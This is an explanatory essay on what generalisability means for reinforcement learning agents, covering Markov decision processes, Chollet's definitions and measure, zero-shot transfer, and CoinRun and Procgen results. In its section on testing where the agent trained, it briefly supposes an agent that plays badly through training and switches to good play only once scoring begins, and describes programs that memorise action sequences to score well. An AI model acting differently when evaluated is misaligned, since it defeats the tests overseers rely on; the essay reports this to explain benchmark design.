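# What generalisability means for reinforcement learning agents and how it differs from transfer learning

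## How reinforcement learning agents are trained and tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, robots that walk, and more recently language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. An agent's generalisability is, broadly, how well it can handle situations that differ from its prior experience. It matters because nobody can train an agent in every situation it will later meet. Researchers disagree about what the term should cover and how to distinguish generalisation from transfer learning, the most closely related concept. Much of that disagreement comes from how they train agents and where they test them.

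### Agents, policies and returns

Training runs in a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to that step. The loop repeats until the episode ends, and then a new episode starts. The agent doesn't need complete knowledge of its environment beforehand. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018), it only has to be able to interact with the environment and collect information.

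The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as a tuple of five parts:

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. R is the reward function, where R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. T is the transition function, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Each episode starts in a state drawn from the probability distribution p. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next.

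A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. If an episode lasts H steps, its return is the total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the chance in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, at every step. Researchers who score agents on Atari games normally report the plain sum.)

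Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A camera, for example, shows only what is in front of it. The model then also includes a set of possible observations and a function that turns each state into an observation, and the policy has to choose actions based on observations.

A language model becomes a reinforcement learning agent when developers treat it as the policy. The text it receives (a request, the results of earlier steps) is the observation, its next message or tool call is the action, and the reward comes mainly from completing the task. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older practice of rewarding a model for a single response, where the episode ended after one step. The agent's first policy is generally a model that has already learned from a large body of text and then from examples of tool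 use (*Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### A parcel robot and four changes

A robot might learn to carry parcels in simulated warehouses. The state includes the positions of the robot, the shelves and the parcels. The observation is a camera image and the current order, and the actions are to drive, turn, lift and set down. The designer gives a reward of 1 for putting the right parcel down at the loading dock, subtracts 0.01 for every second, and subtracts 1 for a collision, which also ends the episode. A delivery in 40 seconds without a collision then has a return of 0.6. Each simulated warehouse, with its own floor plan, lighting and floor surface, is one environment instance and stays the same throughout an episode.

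Suppose the owner now moves the robot to a warehouse it has never seen. The layout may differ, which changes the states where episodes start and the routes that are open. The shelves may have a different colour or lighting, which changes the observations but not the task. A smoother floor changes the transition function, because the robot travels further after the same braking command. The order may name another parcel, which changes the reward function, so the trip that earned 1 yesterday earns nothing today. Unlike the other changes, this one requires giving the robot new information, because it cannot work out through skill alone which parcel to fetch. Kirk and colleagues divide the changes a self-driving car faces in much the same way, into location, light and weather, road surface, and destination.

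Engineers have tested agents on most of these changes. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) tests a change of layout, using a policy that helps to plan routes for many warehouse robots at once. The researchers trained the policy on one map and then ran it, without further training, on four altered maps, including one with longer aisles. On all four, it moved more goods than the planners they compared it with. The maps had to stay the same size because the network received positions as absolute indices, and the paper leaves maps of other sizes to later work.

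*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) ran a similar test of friction with a legged robot. It trained two walking policies in simulation, one on a floor with a friction coefficient fixed at 1.0 and one on floors with coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. It then tested both on a physical robot, on carpet and on a wet vinyl sheet that stood in for ice. The policy trained on varied floors walked more steadily on the vinyl, but the robot slipped with both policies when it walked backward.

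### Testing where the agent trained

In most of machine learning, scoring a model on its own training data is an elementary mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers long did something similar by testing agents in the same environments they were trained in. This was partly because the field developed around the idea of an agent that stays in one environment and keeps improving there, with no separate test stage. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) still recommended that researchers using Atari games, the field's most common benchmark, report the average score over the last episodes of training. They argued that an agent with a separate test ahead of it could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to good play only when scoring began. Simulators could also produce unlimited fresh experience, which seemed enough to prevent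 overfitting.

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues defined evaluation overfitting as doing well in a test without doing well across the range of conditions the test represents, the "target distribution". One form is data overfitting, where a learned policy fits its particular sample of experience too closely. They agreed that this is seldom a concern in reinforcement learning, because simulators supply new data. They worried more about environment overfitting, in which the learning algorithm, through the designer's choices of settings and representations, fits the single environment used to score it. An extreme example is possible in Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. A designer who knows the exercise can submit the optimal policy ready-made,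 and it will outscore every program that actually learns.

Whiteson and colleagues' remedy was to draw environments at random from a distribution and score each agent on fresh draws. They tested this by comparing three versions of one learner on randomised variants of Mountain Car and two other tasks. The first version adjusted to the range of its input values as it went along. The second used one fixed range, wide enough for every variant, and the third, which they called the cheater, received the correct range each time. Over 100 test environments per task, the adjusting version beat the fixed one and roughly matched the cheater. On a single environment this advantage would have disappeared, since the designer could have found out the range in advance. Whiteson and colleagues concede that they built the comparison to favour the adjusting learner, so it is only a proof of concept. They also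 draw a more widely useful distinction between fitting an algorithm to the target distribution, which is desirable, and overfitting, which is tailoring it to the test at the expense of performance on that distribution. If the parcel robot will only ever work in one unchanging warehouse, it is fine for it to memorise that warehouse.

Testing a robot in the warehouse where it trained cannot show whether it has learned to look for the right shelf or has only memorised a route. Suppose every episode starts at the same dock, with the same order, and the simulator has no randomness. The robot could then memorise "forward twelve metres, left, forward four, lift" and its way back, and collect the full return with its camera covered. A robot that looks for the right shelf would get the same score.

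In the original Atari benchmark, each game started in the same state, and the same key presses nearly always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues describe a program called the Brute that does this. It records every sequence it has tried and replays the best one, occasionally making a random change to look for a better one. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for the deep Q-network, which learns with a neural network. The Brute did badly in some other games, but under an earlier scoring protocol it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the new one. The Brute's score in Asterix fell to 308, while the deep Q-network's fell only to 3,123.

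A little noise exposes a stored list of key presses, but it is a much weaker check on a neural network. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that collect objects in small mazes, where the highest possible return was always 2.1. Agents trained on ten mazes of the simplest type reached 2.1 on those mazes but scored below zero on new ones. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes, so that nothing an agent learned there could help it elsewhere. With 1,000 such mazes, the agents still reached about 2.0 in training, which they could only have done by memorising. Sticky actions and random starting points did not reveal this memorisation, because the agents' scores on the training mazes stayed high.

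Fresh data therefore guards against overfitting only while the simulator keeps producing new situations, which a game with a finite set of levels does not. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* (2018), which likened the field's usual practice to testing on the training set, reported overfitting even with 16,000 training levels of a simple platform game. But a high training score does not always mean that an agent has memorised its levels. After training on 10,000 ordinary mazes, the better of two network types that Zhang and colleagues tried scored 2.1 on both the training mazes and new ones. It had also reached a training score of 2.1 with only ten mazes, so the training score alone could not show whether an agent had learned to solve mazes in general or had memorised the ten it trained on.

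Such a test can also miss more than memorised levels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained on the usual Atari games, with sticky actions, on altered versions that should be easier. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball with its paddle, and earlier work had shown that agents learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle. The agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or stands still while the ball moves away from it. Across 15 games with one altered version each, human players improved on 13, while IMPALA, the deep learning agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10. The comparison is uneven because people have a lifetime of experience watching balls and traffic, but it shows that an agent can score very well in its training environment and still do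 much worse on a version of the game that should be easier.

Some engineers now test agents in environments held out from training. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) built 16 simulated layouts of one research centre for an industrial mobile robot, each with different lighting and a different clutter of pallets and forklifts, and held out two for testing. Holding out layouts determines where the robot is tested, but not how different the test layouts should be from the training ones or what the robot may do in them.

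Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in testing or use. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns in simulation for safety and then has to work on a physical device. Transfer learning means using what an agent learned on one task, the source task, to learn or perform better on another, the target task.

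The parcel robot's first week in a new warehouse could involve both, and whether it also involves generalisation depends on the definition. François-Lavet and colleagues use the word for good performance in the same environment after limited data, and also for good performance in a related environment. Kirk and colleagues confine their survey to agents that get no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand, whereas the learners in the 2011 experiment kept adjusting for 70,000 steps in each new environment. A robot that skids on the new floor in the morning but has learned to handle it by the afternoon would fail Kirk and colleagues' test, but might well meet François-Lavet and colleagues' definition. Whether the robot counts as generalising therefore depends on which of the four changes it must cope with and what help it gets.

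## Generalisability as handling situations that deviate from prior experience

The broadest definition of generalisation comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. He informally defined it as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". He meant the definition to cover any AI system, whether it learns or follows hand-written rules. It is part of his argument that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge.

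Generalisability is the degree to which a reinforcement learning agent can handle situations that deviate from its prior experience. This definition adapts Chollet's and is not standard in the field, though several papers use similar ones. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes generalisability as a trained policy's ability to perform effectively in unseen situations. *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) requires good performance in "semantically similar environments", which excludes environments that differ more radically. For agents built on language models, *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) requires consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from the agent's fine-tuning data (the examples used to train a general language model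 further for a particular job). For example, an agent fine-tuned only on Delta's booking site should also be able to book a flight on Frontier's.

### What the words mean for an agent

A "situation" can be as small as a single state. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes putting an agent in states it could never have observed in training but should be able to handle. In the Atari game Amidar, one such minor change sharply reduced the reward a trained agent could collect. For the parcel robot, an example might be a parcel lying in the middle of an aisle in an otherwise familiar warehouse.

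Chollet's phrase "situations (or tasks)" is also broad enough to cover a whole environment instance, such as a new level or warehouse, which is how Kirk and colleagues use the idea, or a whole task. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated world with a vast range of games, then gave them handwritten tasks that the training process could produce only very rarely or not at all. Some of these tasks were set in worlds without ramps, some included unfamiliar players, and in some the researchers interfered halfway through an episode.

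"Prior experience" means at least the agent's training episodes, and on some readings much more. "Handle" can mean earning a high return or reaching the goal, and an agent can reach the goal without earning a high return. With the parcel robot's rewards, a delivery that takes two minutes has a return of −0.2, because the time penalty outweighs the reward of 1. The robot has reached its goal, but the trip is a failure if judged by return.

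### Whose experience counts

Chollet points out that "previously encountered" is ambiguous, because a developer may have encountered a situation that the system has not. System-centric generalisation is a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability of a system, learning or not, to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The distinction disappears if one counts the developer as part of the system.

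Suppose the parcel robot's engineers visit the new warehouse before the robot does. They notice that the shelf labels are yellow and at knee height, so they write a label-finder for such labels, and the robot works well there from its first day. This is generalisation by the system-centric standard, since the robot has never been in the building, but not by the developer-aware standard, since the engineers built what they learned there into the robot. The ready-made Mountain Car policy that Whiteson and colleagues described is an extreme case, in which all the competence comes from the designer.

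Common benchmarks tend to fall short of the developer-aware standard. Even with a suite of fifty video games, the developers know every game in advance and can practise on them all. Randomly generated levels don't fully solve this problem, as Chollet notes, because developers who have the level generator can produce as much training data as they want. A program can also meet the standard without learning. If an engineer writes navigation rules after studying twenty warehouses, and the rules also work in a twenty-first that the engineer has never seen, the program has shown developer-aware generalisation.

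### From none to extreme

Chollet also sorts generalisation into degrees. The lowest is no generalisation, where the system faces no uncertainty. An example is a program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game. The parcel robot would also be at this level if its engineers had listed every state of one fixed warehouse and computed the best action for each.

Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples from a known source after training on many others. The robot shows it if it trains on thousands of floor plans from a generator and then copes with a new plan from the same generator. Chollet describes this as adaptation to "known unknowns", because the engineers know that the plans will vary, and roughly how. In his view, CoinRun, the platform game in which OpenAI measured overfitting, tests only this degree of generalisation, even though the test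 levels are new to the agent.

Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. The robot would have to work in almost any real warehouse, even one where a burst pipe has closed an aisle. Chollet's own examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In 2019, before today's language-model agents, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had achieved this.

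Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A parcel robot with this ability could take over the stock accounts, or help evacuate the building in a fire, without being trained for either. Chollet could give only humans and possibly some other intelligent species as examples.

These degrees are qualitative, and the gap between local and broad is wide. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) has since tried to measure finer steps, using programming problems at controlled distances from each training example. It found that the gains from learning shrink as the distance grows.

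### The case for breadth

The best reason for such a wide definition is that nobody can list in advance everything that will change. The burst pipe is not among the parcel robot's four changes (layout, appearance, friction and order). Any set of test environments is also a list, and the burst pipe is missing from that too. Chollet accepts that a score on a fixed task is a good measure if that task is all anyone wants from the system. Such a score is inadequate if the system must deal with things its creator did not plan for.

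Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the team video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players found strategies within days that reliably beat it. More matches against champions might never have exposed this weakness. Under the broad definition, the losses count as failures to generalise even if nobody had thought of those strategies beforehand.

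The definition is also broad enough to include transfer learning as a form of generalisation, since it mentions tasks as well as situations. Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021) give some support for this in *Procedural Content Generation*, where they reviewed 270 papers on transfer in reinforcement learning and called generalisation the main goal of transfer learning. They found that the source and target tasks most often differed in their transition dynamics, such as friction or weight (115 papers), followed by the position of the goal (95), the starting position (91) and the layout of the level (56). Only 29 papers changed the reward.

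Researchers who study generalisation test many of the same changes but call them new environments. A smoother warehouse floor may therefore be a new task in one paper and another instance of the same task in the next. A definition that depended on this distinction would classify identical experiments differently because of the terms each paper used. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures both transfer and generalisation as gaps in performance. Transfer is the gap between the environment an agent trained in and another one, while generalisation is the gap between a set of training environments and a set of test environments. However, if the two terms are merged, a robot's owner can no longer tell from the claim that it generalises whether it worked at once or needed a week of retraining.

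### Sorting algorithms and general policies

Even a definition this wide does not cover every program that works on new inputs. Chollet says that a sorting algorithm does not generalise to all lists if someone has proved it correct, although it can sort lists that nobody has written down before. Generalisation depends on novelty and uncertainty, and the proof leaves no uncertainty about what the algorithm will do with any list.

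Planning researchers use the word in almost the opposite way. A planning domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of facts and actions. For example, the task in Blocksworld is always to stack blocks into given towers, but the number of blocks, their starting arrangement and the goal vary. A general policy for a class of such problems solves all of them. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) describes a condition that guarantees this. The policy classifies each possible move from one state to another as good or bad. If every state short of the goal has at least one good move, and no chain of good moves leads to a dead end or back to an earlier state, the policy will solve every problem in the class. Proving that this condition holds is like proving a sorting algorithm correct. Planning researchers would consider such a proof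 the best possible evidence that the policy is general, whereas Chollet would say that it leaves nothing to generalise to.

Policies learned by reinforcement learning usually have no such proof, so researchers have to test them. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained policies on small problems from ten domains and tested them on larger ones. In Blocksworld, policies trained on four to seven blocks solved all 23 test problems, which had up to 17 blocks. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls from one room to another, policies trained on up to nine balls with the better of two training methods solved all 20 test problems, which had 12 to 50 balls. Results were perfect or nearly perfect in six of the ten domains.

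More training of the same kind would probably not have fixed the failures in the other four. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, the neural network could not represent whether a vehicle carrying a package was in the right city. It was also trained to minimise the number of steps, but shortest plans in Logistics are so hard to compute that no compact policy can produce them in every case. A compact policy can still deliver every package by a longer route. One version of the method had solved only 8 of the 22 test problems. After the researchers added the missing fact about the city to the state description, it solved 91%. When they also changed the training objective to maximising the chance of reaching the goal without going round in circles, it solved all of them.

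High scores on a sample of problems are weaker evidence of generality than a proof. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) applies the planning researchers' standard to reinforcement learning by asking whether an agent can solve any instance in a target class. It describes two agents that both found the reward almost every time on the test distribution, although only one was general. Since nobody can test every instance in a class, the paper recommends several tests chosen to target particular weaknesses.

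The Blocksworld policies count as generalising under either approach, as far as anyone has tested them. If someone proved one of them correct, its behaviour would not change, but on a strict reading of Chollet it would no longer be generalising. This definition would seem odd to a warehouse owner, who wants a robot that works and would welcome a proof. It makes more sense if the aim is to find out how far a system can go beyond what it and its developers already knew.

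The sorting algorithm also shows why the adapted definition needs a broad reading of "prior experience". If the term covers only training episodes, a sorting algorithm has no prior experience, so every list deviates from it and the algorithm counts as the best possible generaliser. Including the developers' knowledge avoids this, because their proof that the algorithm is correct already covers every list.

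### Comparing two agents

A more serious objection is that the definition can't be used to rank two agents, because it sets no threshold for "deviate" or "handle". Suppose one robot can work in nine out of ten new warehouses that closely resemble its training warehouses. Another can work in only four out of ten new places, but those ten include a cold store and a ship's hold. Which robot is more generalisable depends on how much credit it should get for handling unfamiliar places, which the definition doesn't specify.

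A survey by Zhang, Yang and colleagues describes three agents whose developers all claimed generalisability. One handled objects in various indoor environments, another did similar work indoors and outdoors, and the third carried out web tasks in areas such as travel and shopping. Nobody can tell from these claims which agent generalises best. The survey proposes a standard hierarchy of domains and tasks, so that developers would have to specify "web, travel, ticket booking", for example. It also suggests guarantees with a threshold, such as completing a booking on at least 80% of airline websites without human help.

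Chollet offers a more ambitious answer, a formal measure of "skill-acquisition efficiency". The measure applies to the learner rather than the policy it produces. For the parcel robot, the learner is the training algorithm together with everything the engineers built into it. The measure has four main parts: scope, generalisation difficulty, priors and experience.

Scope is the set of tasks used to compare the learners, such as parcel delivery in warehouses up to a certain size. A policy counts as solving a task if it exceeds that task's skill threshold, θ. For example, the robot could be said to "handle" a warehouse if its average return there is above 0.5.

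The other three parts rely on algorithmic complexity. The complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it has r as an input. A policy is a program, and therefore also a string, so these quantities can express how much of one policy is already present in another. Generalisation difficulty is

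GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

where Sol is the shortest policy that reaches the threshold in the test, and TrainSol is the shortest policy that would have performed optimally in training. GD is 0 if TrainSol is already good enough for the test, and close to 1 if it is almost no help in writing Sol. (Chollet's text calls GD the share of Sol that TrainSol explains, but the formula gives the share left unexplained.)

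If the robot trained in one unchanging warehouse, TrainSol is just a memorised route that provides almost none of Sol, so GD is high. If it trained in thousands of different warehouses, a rule for finding shelves is shorter than a list of thousands of routes, so TrainSol contains that rule and GD is low. GD therefore measures how far the test deviates from training.

The shortest policy that works in training often does poorly on the test. In Chollet's example, a program is trained on two points on a line, where x = −0.75 is false and x = 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit these points is "true if x is greater than 0", but it misclassifies the next point, x = −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. The short rule fails because it leaves out information that wasn't needed until the test.

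Priors, P, are the share of Sol that the learner contains before training starts. If I₀ is the learner in its initial state, then

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | I₀)] / H(Sol)

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training:

E = Σₜ [H(Sol | Iₜ) − H(Sol | Iₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Each term in the sum is how much the data at step t could have reduced the learner's uncertainty about Sol. Irrelevant data, such as camera noise, adds nothing. A slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one in reaching the same skill, because information it failed to absorb the first time still counts as new when it reappears.

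To take account of what the developers built in, Chollet also defines a developer-aware difficulty, GD′ = H(Sol | TrainSol, I₀) / H(Sol). The complete measure is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

ω · θ · Σ_C Pr(C) · GD′ / (P + E)

Here ω is the value one attaches to solving the task. The sum runs over the courses of training, C, that bring the learner to the threshold, and Pr(C) is the probability of C.

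Suppose two learners always reach the threshold on the robot's task, and both have a GD′ of 0.6 and a P of 0.2. If the fast learner needs an E of 0.8, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. If the slow learner needs an E of 1.8, its ratio is 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.3. A sorting algorithm with a proof scores about zero, because the whole solution is present from the start and GD′ is therefore close to zero. Transfer can be measured on the same scale by replacing TrainSol with the shortest solution to another task. This gives the difficulty of getting from that task to this one, for example from fetching parcels to stacking them.

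Nobody can calculate these numbers. The logician Yuri Gurevich points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that H is uncomputable and that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of it. GD also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can add a large constant to every complexity, and because GD is a ratio of complexities, that constant can dominate it. If GD is 1/100 in one language, then in a language where every complexity is a million higher it is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, which moves the same task from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a carefully chosen language, but he thinks the theory is more useful to Chollet's approach as inspiration than as a literal foundation.

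Chollet's practical advice, which doesn't require the formulas, is to choose tasks that both systems can learn, fix a skill level both can reach, make sure they start with similar built-in knowledge, and see which one needs less experience to reach that level. An engineer could compare two ways of training the parcel robot by counting the episodes each needs before its policy averages 0.5 in unfamiliar warehouses, though episodes are only a rough substitute for E. This answers the objection only for systems that learn, and only once someone has chosen the tasks and the threshold, which Chollet acknowledges is partly subjective. An owner choosing between two finished robots that no longer learn can only compare their results in particular warehouses, and the ranking may change with the warehouses.

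## Generalisability as performance in unseen environments without further training

Most experiments on generalisation train policies on some environment instances, then stop training and compare the policies' returns on other instances. Under this definition, an agent's generalisability is its average return on unseen instances without further training. Kirk and colleagues give the fullest account of this definition, which they call zero-shot policy transfer. Despite the word "transfer", the agent does not train on the test instances. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as coping with a new task or domain after "zero practice shots".

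### Contexts and the test score

A Markov decision process describes one environment, but this kind of test needs several. Kirk and colleagues therefore use a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a variable c, the context, that determines which instance the agent is in. In a game with computer-generated levels, the context is the level's seed, a number from which the generator builds the level. In a physics simulator, it might be a friction coefficient. For the parcel robot, c could consist of the floor plan, the lighting, the floor's friction, and the parcel named in the order.

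At the start of each episode, the environment now draws a context c from a probability distribution p(c) before drawing a starting state from a distribution that depends on c. The context stays the same until the episode ends. It can affect the rewards, transitions and observations as well as the starting state, so one model covers all four changes in the robot's new warehouse. Only the set of actions has to be the same in every context.

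The agent may or may not observe the context. The parcel robot sees the order, for example, but nobody tells it the friction coefficient. (A policy with memory could estimate the friction from its first skid, and the definition allows this as long as it happens within the episode.)

Researchers then choose two sets of contexts, C_train and C_test. The agent can interact with instances from C_train for a fixed number of steps or episodes. After that, the aim is to have the highest possible value of

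J(π) = E[ R(π, M_c) ], with c drawn from C_test

M_c is the environment instance that context c produces, and R(π, M_c) is the expected return of policy π in that instance. E is the average over the test contexts, weighted by p(c) rescaled to sum to 1 over those contexts.

Suppose the parcel robot trains in 200 simulated warehouses and is tested in three others, all equally likely. In the first it delivers the parcel in 40 seconds, for a return of 0.6. In the second it takes 60 seconds and gets 0.4. In the third it hits a shelf after 10 seconds and gets −1.1. If it behaves the same way every time, J = (0.6 + 0.4 − 1.1) / 3, or about −0.03. Its returns in the 200 training warehouses don't count towards J, though many papers also report the generalisation gap between training and test returns. If the engineers let the robot practise in the third warehouse until it stops hitting the shelf, its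 later returns there don't count either.

The definition doesn't strictly require the training and test environments to be separate. In Procgen, a widely used set of games, agents train on 200 levels and are tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can make, including the original 200, but there are so many levels that the overlap hardly matters. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, make the separation part of their definition. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) keeps the two sets separate by training on level seeds 0 to 199 and testing only on seeds from 200 upwards.

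### Interpolation and extrapolation

The test's difficulty depends on where its contexts come from. If engineers pick the training and test floor plans at random from the same generator, the test is in-distribution and measures what Chollet calls local generalisation. If the robot trains in simulation and is then tested in a real building, the training and test contexts come from different distributions, so the test is out-of-distribution.

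When a context is a number, such as a friction coefficient, testing an agent on values inside its training range is interpolation, and testing it on values outside that range is extrapolation. Jeen trained agents to control simulated bodies whose mass and damping were 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation). Neither test value occurred in training, so even the interpolation test was out-of-distribution in the strict sense.

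When environments vary in two or more factors, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has trained with each value but never with both together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 is extrapolation. The parcel robot would face a combinatorial test if it had carried light parcels over slippery floors and heavy parcels over dry ones, and then had to carry a heavy parcel over a slippery floor.

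Kirk and colleagues expect standard methods to fail at the harder forms of extrapolation, because a policy doesn't learn in training how to handle values it has never seen. They think success will require something more, such as built-in prior knowledge, assumptions about how the environment varies, or adaptation during the test.

Level seeds don't allow these distinctions because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different levels, so seed 201 isn't "just outside" a training range of 1 to 200. If a benchmark has only seeded levels, researchers can vary the number of training levels but can't test one kind of change at a time. Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine generated content with factors that researchers can set directly.

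All levels of a Procgen game also have the same transition dynamics and rewards, as *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out. The levels differ in layout and appearance, so a good score is no evidence that an agent could handle changes like the parcel robot's smoother floor or new order. This bias towards varying layout and appearance is common. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state (mostly layouts and starting positions) and 29 vary the appearance, but only 20 vary the reward and 19 the dynamics.

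### How many levels CoinRun and Procgen agents needed

In CoinRun, the platform game that OpenAI released in 2018, each level has a single coin at the far right. The player starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving. Touching one ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward. (Later experiments moved the coin to find out whether agents had learned to look for it or just to run right.)

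OpenAI trained nine agents for 256 million steps each, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited number of levels. The researchers then ran every agent, without adjusting its network's weights, for 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and 10,000 on new levels from the same generator. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets, using a small three-layer network and then a deeper one from the IMPALA agent. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved for some of the training sets.

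| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

OpenAI reports that an episode lasted about 100 steps on average, so an agent trained on 100 levels played each one roughly 25,000 times. It still failed on a third of new levels.

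The number of training levels needed for test performance to match training performance depended on the network and the game. With 4,000 training levels, the IMPALA network's test score was within two percentage points of its training score, while the small network's was still 12 points below. In a set of random mazes, an IMPALA network with added memory solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones, and the two rates didn't match until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

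Training on more levels can still raise scores when agents already do as well on unseen levels as on training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 25,600 levels averaged 12.2 points on both training and unseen levels, while agents trained on unlimited levels averaged about 15.9 on both.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen, which includes mazes, a space shooter and a revised CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 levels.

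"Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning" (Cobbe et al., 2020) also reports an experiment in which agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, much as in an Atari game. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general.

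Training on 10,000 or more levels for every experiment would have required too much computation, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended smaller standard tests. On the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps. On the easy setting, they train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours per game on a graphics processor, compared with 24 hours on the hard setting. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) describes the easy setting as the one researchers use most.

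The standard test therefore gives agents 200 training levels, far fewer than many of the games need. A low score means that the algorithm didn't learn enough from those levels, not that reinforcement learning can't produce a policy that works on new ones.

### Where Procgen results stand

Researchers usually put the 16 games on a common scale before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

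R is the agent's average return. R_max is roughly the best possible return, and R_min is the return an agent can get when trained without seeing the screen. In CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so an average return of 8 becomes 0.6.

Jesson and Jiang raised the test score on the 200-level version from 0.43 to 0.70 by showing the network the last 16 frames instead of one, processing the frames with a type of layer that can detect motion, and making the network wider. Both scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

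More recently, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, used a different algorithm and reached a score of 0.674 on test levels, compared with about 0.9 on the 200 training levels. Even the best agents in their study therefore lost about a quarter of their score on new levels. The most common network, the one from IMPALA, reached at most 0.527.

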